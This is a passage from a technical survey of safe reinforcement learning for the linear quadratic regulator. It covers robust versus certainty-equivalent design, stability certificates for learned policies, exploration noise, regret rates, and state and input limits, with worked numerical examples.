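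Dean and colleagues also bound the cost of the resulting controller. Let K* be the best gain for the true system, Φx* the response it produces there, and ζ = (ε_A + ε_B‖K*‖)‖Φx*‖. If ζ is at most 1/5, the square root of the cost exceeds its minimum by at most a fraction 5ζ. When ζ is small, K* itself satisfies the constraints of the design problem, so the optimiser finds a controller whose objective is at least as low as that of K*. The small-gain bound then converts that objective into a bound on the cost for the true system. The fraction is smallest for systems of intermediate difficulty, because strongly damped systems are hard to estimate and unstable ones are hard to control.

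### The example with two uncertain numbers

Suppose the data give the estimates a = 1.2 and b = 1, each of which may be wrong by up to ε. Under the controller u = −kx, the closed-loop factor is a − bk, which lies within ε(1 + k) of 1.2 − k. With k = 1 and ε = 0.1, the factor is between 0 and 0.4, so the controller stabilises every plausible system. The small-gain condition also holds, because ‖Φx‖ is 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 and ‖Δ‖ is therefore at most 1.25 × 0.2 = 0.25, which is below 1.

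In general, the gain k stabilises every system in the set if |1.2 − k| + ε(1 + k) < 1. The gain k = 1.2 allows the largest ε, and works as long as 2.2ε < 1, or ε is below about 0.45. Above that limit, no fixed gain stabilises the whole set. The table compares the certainty-equivalent gain, 0.79, with the gain that has the lowest worst-case cost.

| ε | Gains that stabilise the whole set | Worst cost with k = 0.79 | Lowest worst cost, and its gain |
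|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.33 to 1.91 | 2.48 | 2.37 (k = 0.95) |
| 0.2 | 0.50 to 1.67 | 3.93 | 3.02 (k = 1.15) |
| 0.3 | 0.71 to 1.46 | 15.1 | 4.32 (k = 1.2) |
| 0.4 | 1.00 to 1.29 | unbounded | 10.8 (k = 1.2) |
| 0.5 | none | unbounded | unbounded |

At ε = 0.1 the robust gain hardly helps. At ε = 0.3 it reduces the worst-case cost by more than two thirds, and at ε = 0.4 the certainty-equivalent gain fails to stabilise some of the plausible systems. A robust controller can act more strongly than a certainty-equivalent one. The robust gain is larger here because the plausible system that is hardest to stabilise has the fastest growth and the weakest input.

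With one state variable, the small-gain condition for a fixed gain matches the true limit exactly if the designer picks the best α. With more variables, it can reject controllers that would work. Dean and colleagues point out that their analysis uses only the size of the model errors and ignores that the errors are linear and the same at every step. They expect that using these properties would make the design less conservative.

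### Robust and certainty-equivalent design compared

Dean and colleagues simulated both designs on a system with three state variables. Each variable grows by 1% per step when left alone, is weakly coupled to its neighbours and has its own input. The cost function penalises control effort a thousand times as heavily as deviation, so the best controller applies only weak inputs. Even with perfect knowledge of the system, about 96 or 97% of a deviation remains after each step, which leaves little room for error.

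Each of 100 repetitions involved running the system from rest for six steps at a time with random inputs, fitting a model, estimating its error with the bootstrap and designing the controllers. After 60 of these six-step runs, the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the true system in only about 80 of the 100 repetitions. In the other 20 or so, the design procedure gave no warning of the failure. When the uncertainty is too large, the robust procedure's optimisation problem has no solution, and the solver reports this. Any controller the robust procedure does return stabilises the true system, provided that the error bounds hold.

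When the certainty-equivalent controller stabilised the system, it often had a lower cost than the robust controllers. The bootstrap bounds, which were about twice the true errors, modestly raised the cost of the robust controllers, and restricting the design to fixed gains raised it slightly.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, explained why the certainty-equivalent controller performs so well once it is stable. They proved that its excess cost is at most a constant times ε² when the model error ε is small enough, whereas the bound for the robust design is proportional to ε. The model error shifts the solution of the Riccati equation, and therefore the gain, by an amount proportional to ε. Because the cost is flat around its minimum, a small shift in the gain raises the cost only in proportion to the square of the shift. Since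 ε usually falls as 1/√N with N samples, the excess cost falls as 1/N.

The running example shows this rate. If the true values are a = 1.2 and b = 1 but the estimates are 1.1 and 1.1, the certainty-equivalent gain is 0.67 and its cost is 0.064 above the minimum. Halving the errors, to estimates of 1.15 and 1.05, reduces the excess cost to 0.016, about a quarter of what it was.

However, the constant multiplying ε² is very large because it contains the fifteenth power of a number that exceeds the norms of A, B, K* and the Riccati solution by at least one. In the running example, this power alone is about 11 million. Even with the theorem's unspecified constant set to 1, the guarantee applies only for ε below about 0.00014, compared with 0.066 for the robust design's cost bound. Both limits are far below the values of ε at which the gains actually fail, but like the simulations, they indicate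 that certainty equivalence needs a more accurate model than the robust design does.

The two rates are also only upper bounds, so robust design may not be inherently slower. If the estimates 1.2 and 1 are exact, the gain that minimises the worst-case cost has an excess of 0.077 for ε = 0.1 and 0.018 for ε = 0.05, so its excess also falls to about a quarter when ε is halved.

A variant of the robust design nearly has both advantages. Dean and colleagues fixed γ at 0.999, which amounts to minimising the cost on the estimated system while requiring only that the controller stabilise every plausible system. The resulting controllers performed nearly an order of magnitude better than those from the full search over γ, although Dean and colleagues did not prove how much data this variant needs. As Mania and colleagues explain, once the error is small, the stability constraint has no effect and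 the variant returns the certainty-equivalent controller.

A designer can also apply the small-gain condition to a certainty-equivalent gain, without solving the full robust problem. If the gain passes, it is safe to use and likely to perform well. In the running example, it passes up to ε ≈ 0.33. Between 0.33 and 0.45, the designer needs a robust gain instead, and beyond 0.45 a fixed gain requires more data or prior knowledge.

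### Certifying a learned nonlinear policy

The small-gain argument allows the uncertain part of the loop to be nonlinear and to change over time, so it can cover a neural network in training. Kretchmar combines a conventional controller with a learning network and treats the network as one more source of bounded error.

Suppose the running example has the fixed controller u = −x, and a network adds a correction f(x) with f(0) = 0. The closed loop is then x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + f(x(t)) + w(t). If the slope of f lies between −ξ and ξ, then at each x, f(x) equals δx for some δ in that range, and the loop is stable as long as ξ < 0.8. This holds for any number of layers and any weights that keep the slope within the limit, even if the network changes at every step. If a and b are each uncertain by 0.1, the limit on ξ falls to about 0.67, because the model error and the network's correction both reduce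 the same stability margin.

A neural network can recover some of the performance that a robust controller gives up for its stability guarantee. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Static and Dynamic Stability*, Anderson, Young and colleagues describe the network's behaviour with integral quadratic constraints, which are inequalities on the signals that enter and leave a component, summed over time. Their networks use the tanh function, whose output always lies between zero and its input, so it acts like multiplication by an unknown factor between 0 and 1. A separate constraint covers changes in the weights during learning. On a simple control task, learning with these constraints reached the same final performance as learning without them, but the unconstrained system could become unstable for a period during learning.

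The calculation requires the actual weights of the network, and the learner has to work out a new safe region as the weights change. This quickly becomes intractable as networks grow. Jin and Lavaei (2018), in *Stability-Certified Reinforcement Learning*, avoid the problem by ignoring the weights and limiting only the slopes of the policy, meaning the rate at which each output changes with each measurement. They consider systems in continuous time of the form

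dx/dt = Ax + Bu + g(x),

where A is stable, possibly thanks to an existing controller, and g is a nonlinear part that may be uncertain but satisfies a known integral quadratic constraint. The input is u = π(x) + e, where π is the learned policy and e is the exploration signal.

For each output i and measurement j, the designer sets a lower and an upper limit on the slope. These limits imply that the policy's output is a sum of terms q_ij = δ_ij x_j, where each δ_ij lies within its limits, and each term satisfies a quadratic inequality. A semidefinite program then searches for a matrix P such that the stored energy V = xᵀPx satisfies

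dV/dt + |x|²/γ − γ|e|² < 0

for every policy within the limits. Here γ denotes the gain of the loop and may be greater than 1. Integrating the inequality from rest shows that, up to any time T, the summed square of the state is at most γ² times that of the exploration signal. If the program has a solution, the learner may change the policy at will within the slope limits.

For linear systems, Jin and Lavaei also show that the test is not much stricter than necessary. It fails only if some component that obeys the same limits on the ratio of q_ij to x_j could make the loop unstable. The class of components that obey these limits is larger than the set of policies with bounded slopes, so the test can still reject a safe set of policies.

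The researchers tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, four aircraft had to fly in formation, each seeing only its distance from its neighbours. Limiting only the overall steepness of the policies, known as the Lipschitz constant, gave a certificate up to a value of 0.8. The limit rose to 1.2 when the calculation accounted for which measurements each aircraft could see. It reached 2.5 when the researchers also monitored the signs of the slopes during learning and allowed only a small margin in the other direction. Signs matter in the running example too, where the slope of f can go down to −1.2 instead of −0.8 before the loop becomes unstable, provided it is never positive. The learned policy had a cost of 41.0, compared with 58.3 for the existing controller.

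The other task was to keep the frequency steady in a model of the New England power grid. The three certified limits were 0.4, 0.6 and 1.1, and learning reduced the cost from 50.8 to 23.9. To enforce a limit, the learner scaled down the network's weights whenever the Lipschitz constant exceeded it. Without this step, the Lipschitz constant grew without bound. The policy did slightly better at first, but after about 500 iterations its performance deteriorated until it had lost all its gains and began to destabilise the grid.

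These certificates require more prior knowledge than Dean and colleagues' design from data. The designer needs a stabilising controller from the start, a description of the linear part, and a bound on everything else. The bound on the grid's nonlinear part holds only while the generators' phase angles differ by at most 60 degrees. The stability theorem limits the total energy of the deviations but not their peak, so a large enough disturbance could push the grid outside the region the certificate covers.

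## Adding exploration noise while the system stays stable

A robust controller stabilises every system in the uncertainty set, but running it with a fixed gain leaves the uncertainty in some directions unchanged. To reduce that uncertainty, the learner adds random noise to the control input, which makes control worse. In a linear system, however, this noise cannot make a stable loop unstable.

Take the running example with u = −x + η, where η is noise of variance σ² drawn independently at each step. The closed loop is

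x(t+1) = 0.2x(t) + η(t) + w(t).

The noise adds to the next state just as the disturbance does. It doesn't change the factor 0.2, so a deviation still shrinks to a fifth of its size at each step. With disturbances of variance 1 and noise of variance σ², the long-run variance of the state is (1 + σ²)/(1 − 0.04), which is 1.04 without noise and 2.08 when σ² = 1. With more state variables, the noise adds σ²BBᵀ to the covariance of the disturbances and leaves A + BK unchanged.

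Even when exploration noise leaves the system stable, it can raise the cost and push the system outside its limits. With equal weights on deviation and effort, noise of variance 1 raises the average cost per step from 2.08 to 5.17 and the share of steps outside the band [−3, 3] from 0.33% to 3.8%.

### The epoch algorithm

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2018), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Adaptive Control of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, combined noise with robust design in an algorithm that divides the run into epochs. The learner starts with a controller that stabilises the true system. In epoch i it does the following:

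1. It runs the current controller for T_i steps and adds independent Gaussian noise of variance σ_i² to every input.
2. It fits A and B by least squares to the data from this epoch.
3. It computes a new error bound ε_i, proportional to (σ_w/σ_i)√((n+p)/T_i).
4. It solves the robust design problem for the new estimate and bound, which gives the controller for the next epoch.

Each epoch is twice as long as the one before, and the noise variance falls as T_i^(−1/3). An epoch eight times as long therefore has half the noise variance. The estimation error also halves, because eight times the data reduces it by a factor of 2.83 and the weaker noise increases it by a factor of 1.41. The table applies this schedule to the running example, with a first epoch of 100 steps and the gain held at 1.

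| Epoch | Steps | Noise variance | Standard error of b | State variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 2.08 |
| 4th | 800 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.56 |
| 7th | 6,400 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 1.30 |
| 10th | 51,200 | 0.125 | 0.0125 | 1.17 |

Every new controller stabilises the true system as long as the error bounds hold, but switching between stable loops can still make the state grow. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 10) and (0, 0.5) and its transpose both have spectral radius 0.5, but alternating between them multiplies some states by about 100 every two steps. Long epochs give the effects of a switch time to decay. Dean and colleagues also restrict the design to responses that decay at least as fast as Cρ^k after k steps, with the same C and ρ < 1 in every epoch. They describe bounding these transients as the main difficulty of the proof.

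C and ρ depend on how fast the best closed loop of the true system decays, so the algorithm as stated needs some advance knowledge of the system, both to choose these values and to set the length of the first epoch. In the running example, the formula for that length gives about 1,300 steps, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, although a few dozen noisy steps would be enough to find a robust gain.

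### Why the regret grows as T^(2/3)

Within an epoch, the cost exceeds the optimum for two reasons. The noise adds an amount per step proportional to σ_i²/σ_w². The controller adds another because it comes from an imperfect model, and for the robust design the bound on this excess is proportional to the previous epoch's error, ε_(i−1). The regret in epoch i is therefore of order

T_i (σ_i²/σ_w² + ε_(i−1)) J*.

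Now let the noise variance be σ_w²T_i^(−α) and look for the best α. The estimation error is then of order T_i^(−(1−α)/2), and the regret in the epoch is of order

T_i^(1−α) + T_i^((1+α)/2).

A larger α means less noise, which lowers the first term, but also a worse model, which raises the second. The exponents are equal when 1 − α = (1 + α)/2, so α = 1/3 and both terms grow as T_i^(2/3). Because the epochs double in length, the sum over epochs is at most a constant multiple of the last epoch's term, so the total regret is of order T^(2/3) up to logarithmic factors. The average excess cost per step falls as T^(−1/3), so halving it takes a run eight times as long.

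The theorem's guarantee holds simultaneously for all T with probability at least 1 − δ. Its constant contains the sixteenth power of 1/(1 − ρ*), where ρ* is the decay rate of the best closed loop. This factor is about 4,200 in the running example, and about 10²² for a loop that retains 96% of a deviation at each step. Dean and colleagues regard this dependence as an artefact of their analysis.

The exponent 2/3 is exact for this noise schedule. Over T steps, the schedule's noise variances sum to an amount of order T^(2/3), and the regret cannot be of smaller order because noise adds to the control cost in proportion to its variance. The learner has to deviate from the best input to learn what a fixed gain leaves undetermined. In the running example, noise of variance σ² around the best gain adds about 2.95σ² per step. Reaching a standard error of 0.1 for b therefore adds about 295 to the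 total cost, whether the learner uses variance 1 for 100 steps or variance 0.01 for 10,000 steps. Halving the standard error quadruples the added cost.

### A simulated comparison

Dean and colleagues tested the algorithm on the system they used for their earlier design, in which each of three variables grows by 1% per step. This time the cost function weighted deviation ten times as heavily as effort. They ran each method 500 times, for 2,000 steps each time. Before each run, they collected 100 steps of data using a stabilising controller with added noise of variance 1, and these steps did not count towards the regret.

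The robust method was compared with three others. The optimistic method searched for the most favourable plausible system by gradient descent, with no guarantee of finding it. Thompson sampling drew a plausible system at random and used the best controller for it. The nominal method used the certainty-equivalent controller with the same noise schedule as the robust method.

All four methods had very similar regret at the median and the 90th percentile. The robust method did better on a different measure, the long-run cost of keeping an epoch's controller forever, so an operator who stopped the learning early would have had a better controller. Results were similar on a second system that was unstable and prone to large transients.

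The researchers gave every method that uses an error bound the true estimation errors, which no real learner has, and this limits what the results can show about safety. In a separate test they doubled and tripled these errors, and the regret rose only modestly, but even the inflated values were based on the true errors and not estimated from data.

The noise was also much weaker than in the theorem. Its standard deviation, rather than its variance, was a small constant times T_i^(−1/3). In the main comparison, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.01 for an epoch of 1,000 steps, while the disturbances had a standard deviation of 1. In the running example, the standard error for b after 1,000 steps with such weak noise would be about 3, so the added noise can't have contributed much to the estimates.

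Changing the controller between epochs also provided information. The optimistic method and Thompson sampling added no noise, yet their estimates were about as good as those of the robust method. Dean and colleagues suspect that switching controllers reveals more about the system than current theory accounts for. For instance, in the running example, a gain of 1 reveals that a − b = 0.2 and a gain of 0.8 reveals that a − 0.8b = 0.4. Together, these equations give a = 1.2 and b = 1.

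### Reaching regret of order √T

The exponent 2/3 comes from a bound in which the excess cost of the robust controller is proportional to the model error. For a certainty-equivalent controller it is proportional to the square of the error, once the error is small. Mania and colleagues put this into the same calculation. With noise of variance σ², the squared error after T steps is of order 1/(σ²T), so the regret is of order

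1/σ² + Tσ².

The two terms balance when σ² is of order T^(−1/2), which gives regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. The learner can therefore reduce its noise faster than in the robust algorithm and still learn enough. Mania and colleagues credit Faradonbeh and colleagues with first observing that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves this rate.

In the running example, suppose the learner adds all its noise early, with variances that sum to E, and then keeps the resulting gain. The loop reveals a − bk without added noise, so b is the main unknown, and its standard error is 1/√E. The noise adds 2.95E to the regret in total, and the error in the gain adds about 0.26/E per step. Over a million steps, the regret is about 2,850 for E = 100, 1,740 for E = 300 and 3,210 for E = 1,000. If the run is a hundred times as long, the best E and the regret at that E are both ten times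 as large.

Cohen, Koren and Mansour (2019), in *Learning Linear-Quadratic Regulators Efficiently with only √T Regret*, reached the same rate by making the optimistic approach computationally efficient. Their algorithm optimises over the joint long-run covariance matrix of the state and input, which turns the LQR problem into a semidefinite program. The program's constraints enforce the estimated dynamics but allow smaller disturbances for controllers that move the state and input in directions with little data. This lowers the predicted cost of those controllers, which makes them more likely to be chosen, so the learner explores. The learner computes a new controller only when the determinant of a matrix that accumulates the data has doubled.

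These faster rates still depend on good initial knowledge of the system. Cohen and colleagues assume a known stabilising controller, known bounds on the system and on the optimal cost, and an initial estimate close to the true system. They argue that requiring a stabilising controller is reasonable, since operators of real systems usually know how to reset them before the state grows too large. Their constants are so large that, in the running example, the algorithm would keep its first controller for an entire million-step run. The guarantee of Mania and colleagues requires a controllable system and an initial model accurate enough for the certainty-equivalent controller to stabilise it.

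*Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR* (Simchowitz and Foster, 2020) removed the need for controllability and for prior bounds on the system's parameters. Its analysis covers any system that some linear controller can stabilise. It also lets the learner use its estimate of the system and the estimate's error bound to check whether the certainty-equivalent controller stabilises the true system. Until that check succeeds, the learner needs another controller, such as a robust one, to keep the state bounded.

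### Why no learner can do better than √T

Simchowitz and Foster proved that when the dynamics are unknown, for every sufficiently non-degenerate system and every learning algorithm, the regret is at least of order √T on some nearby system. Some researchers had hoped for regret that grows only with the logarithm of T, because the cost curves upwards around the best gain. Such curvature is enough for logarithmic regret in many simpler learning problems, and in linear control when the learner knows the dynamics.

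The proof considers a system (A₀, B₀) with best gain K₀, along with the systems (A₀ − ΔK₀, B₀ + Δ), which have the same closed loop under K₀. The best gains for these other systems differ from K₀ by an amount proportional to the size of Δ. In the running example, the best gain is 0.79. The system with a = 1.28 and b = 1.1 behaves almost identically to the example system under that gain, but its best gain is 0.82.

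To have low regret on all these systems, a learner must tell them apart so that it can find the right gain for each. This requires deviating from K₀, which adds regret on the original system. The best trade-off between this added regret and the regret from using the wrong gain is of order √T. The nearby systems can lie in a small neighbourhood, so on a long enough run the bound applies even to a learner that starts with a good model.

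With n state variables and p inputs, the optimal regret is of order √(p²nT). Simchowitz and Foster show that certainty equivalence with added noise achieves this if the learner keeps refining its model over epochs that double in length. The learner can tell how the closed loop behaves from the disturbances alone, and the squared error in those n² directions falls as 1/t. Only the remaining np directions depend on the added noise, and their squared error falls more slowly, as 1/√t. The earlier bound of Mania and colleagues was of order √((n+p)³T). For ten state variables and one input, the new bound is about 11 times smaller, ignoring constants.

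Simple random noise is therefore nearly as good as any exploration strategy for this problem, at least in how regret grows with T and the dimensions. This is unusual. Simchowitz and Foster point out that the same strategy can take exponentially long in an MDP with separate transition probabilities for each state and action.

### Aiming the noise at what matters for cost

An optimal growth rate leaves room for improvement over a short run. Suppose a system has two inputs, and the cost function penalizes one so heavily that a good controller hardly uses it. If both inputs received equal noise, much of the exploration cost would go toward learning the effect of the heavily penalized input, which barely changes the best controller.

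Umenberger, Schön and colleagues (2019), in *Robust exploration in linear quadratic reinforcement learning*, choose the gain and the noise together. Their controller is u = Kx + η, where η has a covariance matrix that the optimiser may shape, so that some inputs get more noise than others. Instead of a single error bound, they describe the uncertainty by the matrix

D = (1/(σ_w²c)) Σ z(t)z(t)ᵀ,

where z(t) stacks the state and input and c depends on the chosen confidence. The plausible systems are those whose error X = [Â − A, B̂ − B]ᵀ makes I − XᵀDX positive semidefinite. This set is narrow in directions with much data and wide in directions with little. It applies directly to a single run, although its stated probability is Bayesian and treats all values of A and B as equally likely beforehand.

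At the start of each epoch, the learner plans several epochs ahead by solving a semidefinite program. It predicts how much each candidate controller and noise level would add to D, and how much the larger D would reduce the worst-case cost later. Adding noise is worthwhile if this later reduction exceeds the noise's immediate cost. The learner applies the first part of the plan, then plans again at the next epoch with the new data.

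To keep the program convex, Umenberger and colleagues assume that the estimates of A and B will not change in future epochs, and they approximate the cost of each epoch by a long-run average. These simplifications affect how well the learner aims its exploration, but they don't weaken the stability guarantee for the controller it is about to apply, because the program bases that guarantee on the actual data and requires it to hold for every system in the current set.

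Simulations tested targeted exploration on a system with three state variables and two inputs for 1,000 steps, divided into ten epochs, and repeated the experiment 100 times. One competitor was a robust controller without noise. The other added noise to a robust controller until its worst-case cost for the current epoch matched that of targeted exploration. The controller without noise often had a lower cost at first but a higher cost later, and targeted exploration had the lowest total cost. Targeted exploration also left more uncertainty in the least-known direction than the competitor with noise did, so its advantage came from what it learned about the system rather than from learning more.

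A hardware test then applied the method to a small servo motor coupled to a simulated linear system with five state variables. An existing feedback controller ran for half a second and supplied 250 data points. The learner controlled the combined system for the next 2.5 seconds at 500 steps per second, updating its controller every half second. Over five trials, targeted exploration had a clearly lower cost than the competing method with noise. The trials did not include the robust controller without noise, so they do not show whether exploration lowered the total cost in so short a run.

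## Keeping state and input within limits while learning

The learner has to keep the system within its limits, such as a maximum temperature or a valve's range, while exploration noise acts on it. This requires calculating how far the state and input can move, as well as checking that they eventually return.

Suppose that the disturbances in the running example never exceed 0.5 in size, that the state starts at zero, and that it must stay between −1.5 and 1.5. Under u = −kx, the worst case is a run of disturbances of full size whose effects all add up. The state can then approach

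0.5 × (1 + |1.2 − k| + |1.2 − k|² + …) = 0.5/(1 − |1.2 − k|).

This is 0.625 for k = 1 but 5 for k = 0.3. Gains from 0.2 to 2.2 are stabilising, but only those between about 0.53 and 1.87 satisfy the limit.

With more state variables, each limit takes the form fᵀx ≤ β, where the vector f picks out the quantity to limit. The system response Φx(k) gives the effect of a disturbance k steps later, so from a start at zero the largest possible value of fᵀx is

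w_max × Σ over k of ‖fᵀΦx(k)‖₁,

where w_max bounds every entry of the disturbance and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. The expression is convex in the system response, and the same holds for input limits with Φu. Dean, Tu and colleagues (2019), in *Safely Learning to Control the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, therefore add these limits to the robust design problem and still have a convex problem to solve.

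### Tightening the limits by the model error

The learner computes the worst case on its estimated model, but the true system's state or input may exceed it. In the robust design, model error affects the loop as if the disturbances were multiplied by (I + Δ)⁻¹. Bounding the energy of signals was enough for stability, but state and input limits apply to peak values, so the learner now needs a bound τ on how much Δ can amplify a signal's peak. If τ is below 1, disturbances of size at most w_max grow to at most w_max/(1 − τ). When the system starts at zero, the learner can equivalently keep w_max and reduce the limit from β to (1 − τ)β, which is called constraint tightening.

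If k = 1 and the estimates of a and b (1.2 and 1) can each be wrong by up to ε = 0.1, each error contributes 0.125 to τ. This gives τ = 0.25, the same as the earlier bound on ‖Δ‖, so the learner has to plan as though the limit were 1.125 instead of 1.5. Its planned worst case is 0.625, which becomes 0.625/0.75 = 0.83 on the least favourable plausible system. A direct calculation gives the same result, since the true closed-loop factor could be as high as 0.4 and 0.5/(1 − 0.4) = 0.83.

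Dean and colleagues' published condition for τ uses the larger of the two terms instead of their sum. In this example, that would give 0.125 and a predicted worst case of 0.71, which is too low, so the sum is the safe choice.

The margin grows with the larger of w_max and the initial state, so a start away from zero needs a wider margin. From x = 1.4, the method allows for a state of 1.34 after one step, although no plausible system can exceed 1.06. Predictive controllers often use a different approximation. They treat the whole model error as an extra disturbance and use the state and input limits to bound its size. As Dean and colleagues point out, loosening the limits therefore makes the assumed disturbance larger. In the example, widening the permitted range of both state and input from ±1.5 to ±5 would raise the predicted worst case from 1.0 to about 1.9, even though the system would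 not have changed.

### How much noise fits inside the limits

Gaussian exploration noise is unbounded, so it can push the state or input past any hard limit. Dean and colleagues instead use bounded noise, u = Kx + η, where each entry of η has magnitude at most σ_η. The noise reaches the state through B, so the learner designs the controller for disturbances of size w_max + ‖B‖σ_η. Because ‖B‖ is unknown, the learner substitutes an upper bound. If the design problem has a solution, the learner can explore at that noise level without violating the limits.

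In the example with ε = 0.1, b is at most 1.1 and the closed-loop factor at most 0.4. The noise must satisfy

(0.5 + 1.1σ_η)/(1 − 0.4) ≤ 1.5,

which allows σ_η up to 0.36. The table repeats the calculation for other errors. Its last column assumes disturbances spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 and noise that is +σ_η or −σ_η with equal probability.

| Parameter error ε | Largest closed-loop factor | Largest safe noise | Steps for a standard error of 0.01 in b |
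|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.08 | 120,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 6,300 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 3,000 |
| 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.63 | 2,100 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.70 | 1,700 |

Learning thus allows more exploration. At an error of 0.02 the learner may use noise of 0.63, which makes each step about three times as informative as at an error of 0.1. Exploration is very slow at an error of 0.2, and above about 0.23 even u = −x without noise might break the limit. A learner that starts above that error needs other knowledge or a different gain.

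A controller that keeps the state further from its limits can tolerate more noise. With ε = 0.1, raising the gain k from 1 to 1.2 increases the largest safe noise from 0.36 to 0.61, although the controller becomes less efficient. Input limits can reduce the safe noise. With k = 1, noise of 0.36 means inputs of up to 1.86, so if the actuator can supply only 1.7, the safe noise falls to 0.31.

Dean and colleagues tested their method in simulation on a double integrator, a system with a position and a velocity in which the input changes the velocity. Both states had to stay within ±8 and the input within ±4, with disturbances of at most 0.1 and initial model errors of 0.1. The learning controller stayed within these limits while adding noise of up to 0.5, five times the largest disturbance. Over 400 trials, the estimation errors fell as data accumulated. With the error down to 0.001 and no added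 noise, the controller could start from states closer to the limits. When the state started far from zero, a separate robust controller first had to bring it closer.

They also bounded the cost of the controller that the learner designs at the end. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to the model error, as in the problem without limits. The other part is the extra cost of obeying slightly stricter limits than necessary. This part is zero at small errors if the best controller stays away from the limits, but positive at any error if it reaches them. In the double integrator, the problem with stricter limits had no solution at errors of 0.05 or more, but at errors of 0.03 or less its solution was near-optimal.

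The guarantee during learning depends on known error bounds for the initial model estimate. It also depends on a separate bound on the disturbance. If the designer assumes that disturbances never exceed 0.5 and one reaches 0.8, being cautious about model error does not restore the guarantee.

### Changing controllers without breaking a limit

In this method, the learner gathers all its data under one controller and then designs another. To improve during the run, it has to switch controllers repeatedly, and a switch can push the state or input past its limit even if each controller is safe on its own.

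Consider the system x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t) + w(t), again with disturbances of at most 0.5, and a state limit of 1. A prompt controller cancels each disturbance after one step, with u(t) = −0.9w(t−1), so the state never exceeds 0.5. A slow controller waits one step longer, with u(t) = −0.81w(t−2), so the state never exceeds 0.95. If the learner switches from the prompt controller to the slow one, the slow controller's first input corrects a disturbance that has already been cancelled and leaves the latest one uncorrected. The state can then reach 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81), or about 1.36, which is over the limit.

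*Safe Adaptive Learning-based Control for Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulators with Regret Guarantees* (Li, Das and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by changing the policy gradually. If the learner in the example moves from one controller to the other in 100 equal steps, the mismatch adds at most about 0.04, and the state stays below 1. When the model is uncertain, the old and new estimates have different sets of safe policies, and the straight path from the old policy to the new one may leave both sets. The algorithm therefore moves first to an intermediate policy that belongs to both sets, and then to the new one.

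The controllers compute the input from estimated past disturbances, as in the example, and the noise is bounded. The learner tightens the limits by four margins, which cover the model error, the exploration noise, the effects of disturbances older than the controller's memory, and the gradual change of policy. If the first design problem has a solution with some slack, and the margins do not grow from one episode to the next, every later design problem also has a solution. Engineers call this recursive feasibility. It matters because a controller with no permitted input can no longer keep the system safe.

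The algorithm learns in a single run without resets. Each episode is twice as long as the last and begins with exploration, using noise of constant size, then continues without noise. In an episode of length T, exploration takes about T^(2/3) steps and gives a model error of order T^(−1/3). Exploration and the remaining model error each add regret of order T^(2/3). For a learner that explored throughout, the same analysis would give a bound of T^(3/4), because the learner would have to keep a margin proportional to the size of the noise.

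The regret bound of T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, is measured against the best linear controller that respects the limits for every permitted disturbance. The inputs always stay within their limits, and the states do so with a probability that the designer chooses. For these guarantees to hold, the designer must supply a small enough initial uncertainty set, a single controller that stabilises every system in it, and an initial state close to zero. Some linear policy must also satisfy all the limits by a margin.

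The margins in the proof are very conservative. For the example with k = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives a model-error margin larger than the entire limit of 1.5, while the exact calculation above gives only 0.21. Li and colleagues list smaller margins among the remaining improvements.

### Limits that hold with a stated probability

When disturbances have no clear maximum, designers usually replace the hard limit with a probabilistic one, called a chance constraint:

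P(fᵀx(t) ≤ β) ≥ 1 − δ.

If the state is Gaussian with mean zero, this is a limit on its variance. If the disturbances have variance 1, as before, and x may exceed 3 with a probability of at most 1%, the state's standard deviation can be at most 3/2.33 = 1.29, and its variance at most 1.66. Under u = −x + η, where η is now Gaussian, the noise can have a variance of up to 0.60 if the model is exact. Parameter errors of up to 0.02 reduce this to 0.55, and errors of up to 0.1 reduce it to 0.33. The learner can again add more noise as its parameter estimates improve.

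A chance constraint is a weaker guarantee than a hard limit. A 1% chance of violation per step allows an average of ten violations in a thousand steps, or twenty if the lower limit of −3 has its own 1%. The constraint also does not restrict how far the state goes past the limit. Hard limits rule out all violations, but they require a reliable bound on the disturbances, and a bound wide enough to be reliable can leave no controller that satisfies the limits. The Gaussian calculation needs no such bound, but it requires the right distribution, and the probability of rare, large disturbances is hard to estimate from data.

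*Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Schiffer and Janson, 2025) limits the expected next state, ax + bu, rather than the state itself. If disturbances are bounded, this is equivalent to a hard limit on the state. In the earlier example, keeping the expected state within ±1 keeps the actual state within ±1.5. If disturbances are Gaussian with variance 1, keeping the expected state within ±1 means the actual state has at most a 2.3% chance per step of leaving ±3.

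### Regret when the limits bind

Limits can force the learner away from the flat minimum of the cost, where small errors in the gain barely raise it. If the bounded example had a limit of 0.7, the best gain of 0.79 would violate it, and the learner would need a gain of at least 0.91. The cost is no longer flat there, so adding a safety margin of 0.01 to the gain raises the cost by about 0.4%, and a margin of 0.02 raises it by about 0.8%. An excess proportional to the error led to regret of order T^(2/3) for the robust algorithm without limits, and the same rate appears in the bound by Li and colleagues.

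Schiffer and Janson showed that, with one state variable and one input, the regret can still be of order √T. No algorithm can do better in general, because the problem without limits is a special case in which the limits are too loose to matter. They compare the learner with the best truncated linear controller, which applies u = −Kx unless that would take the expected next state past a limit, in which case it chooses the input that takes the expected next state exactly to the limit. This is a stronger benchmark than a linear controller. Gaussian disturbances can make the state arbitrarily large, so the only linear controller that always keeps the expected state within its limits is the one that cancels the dynamics completely (k = 1.2 in the running example).

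Truncation also helps the learner. With k = 0.79 and the expected state limited to ±1, truncation begins when x is beyond about ±2.4, which happens in roughly one step in forty. Because the input changes by −0.79 per unit of x within that range and by −1.2 per unit outside it, the learner can determine both a and b from the data without added noise, as it can when the controller switches between two gains.

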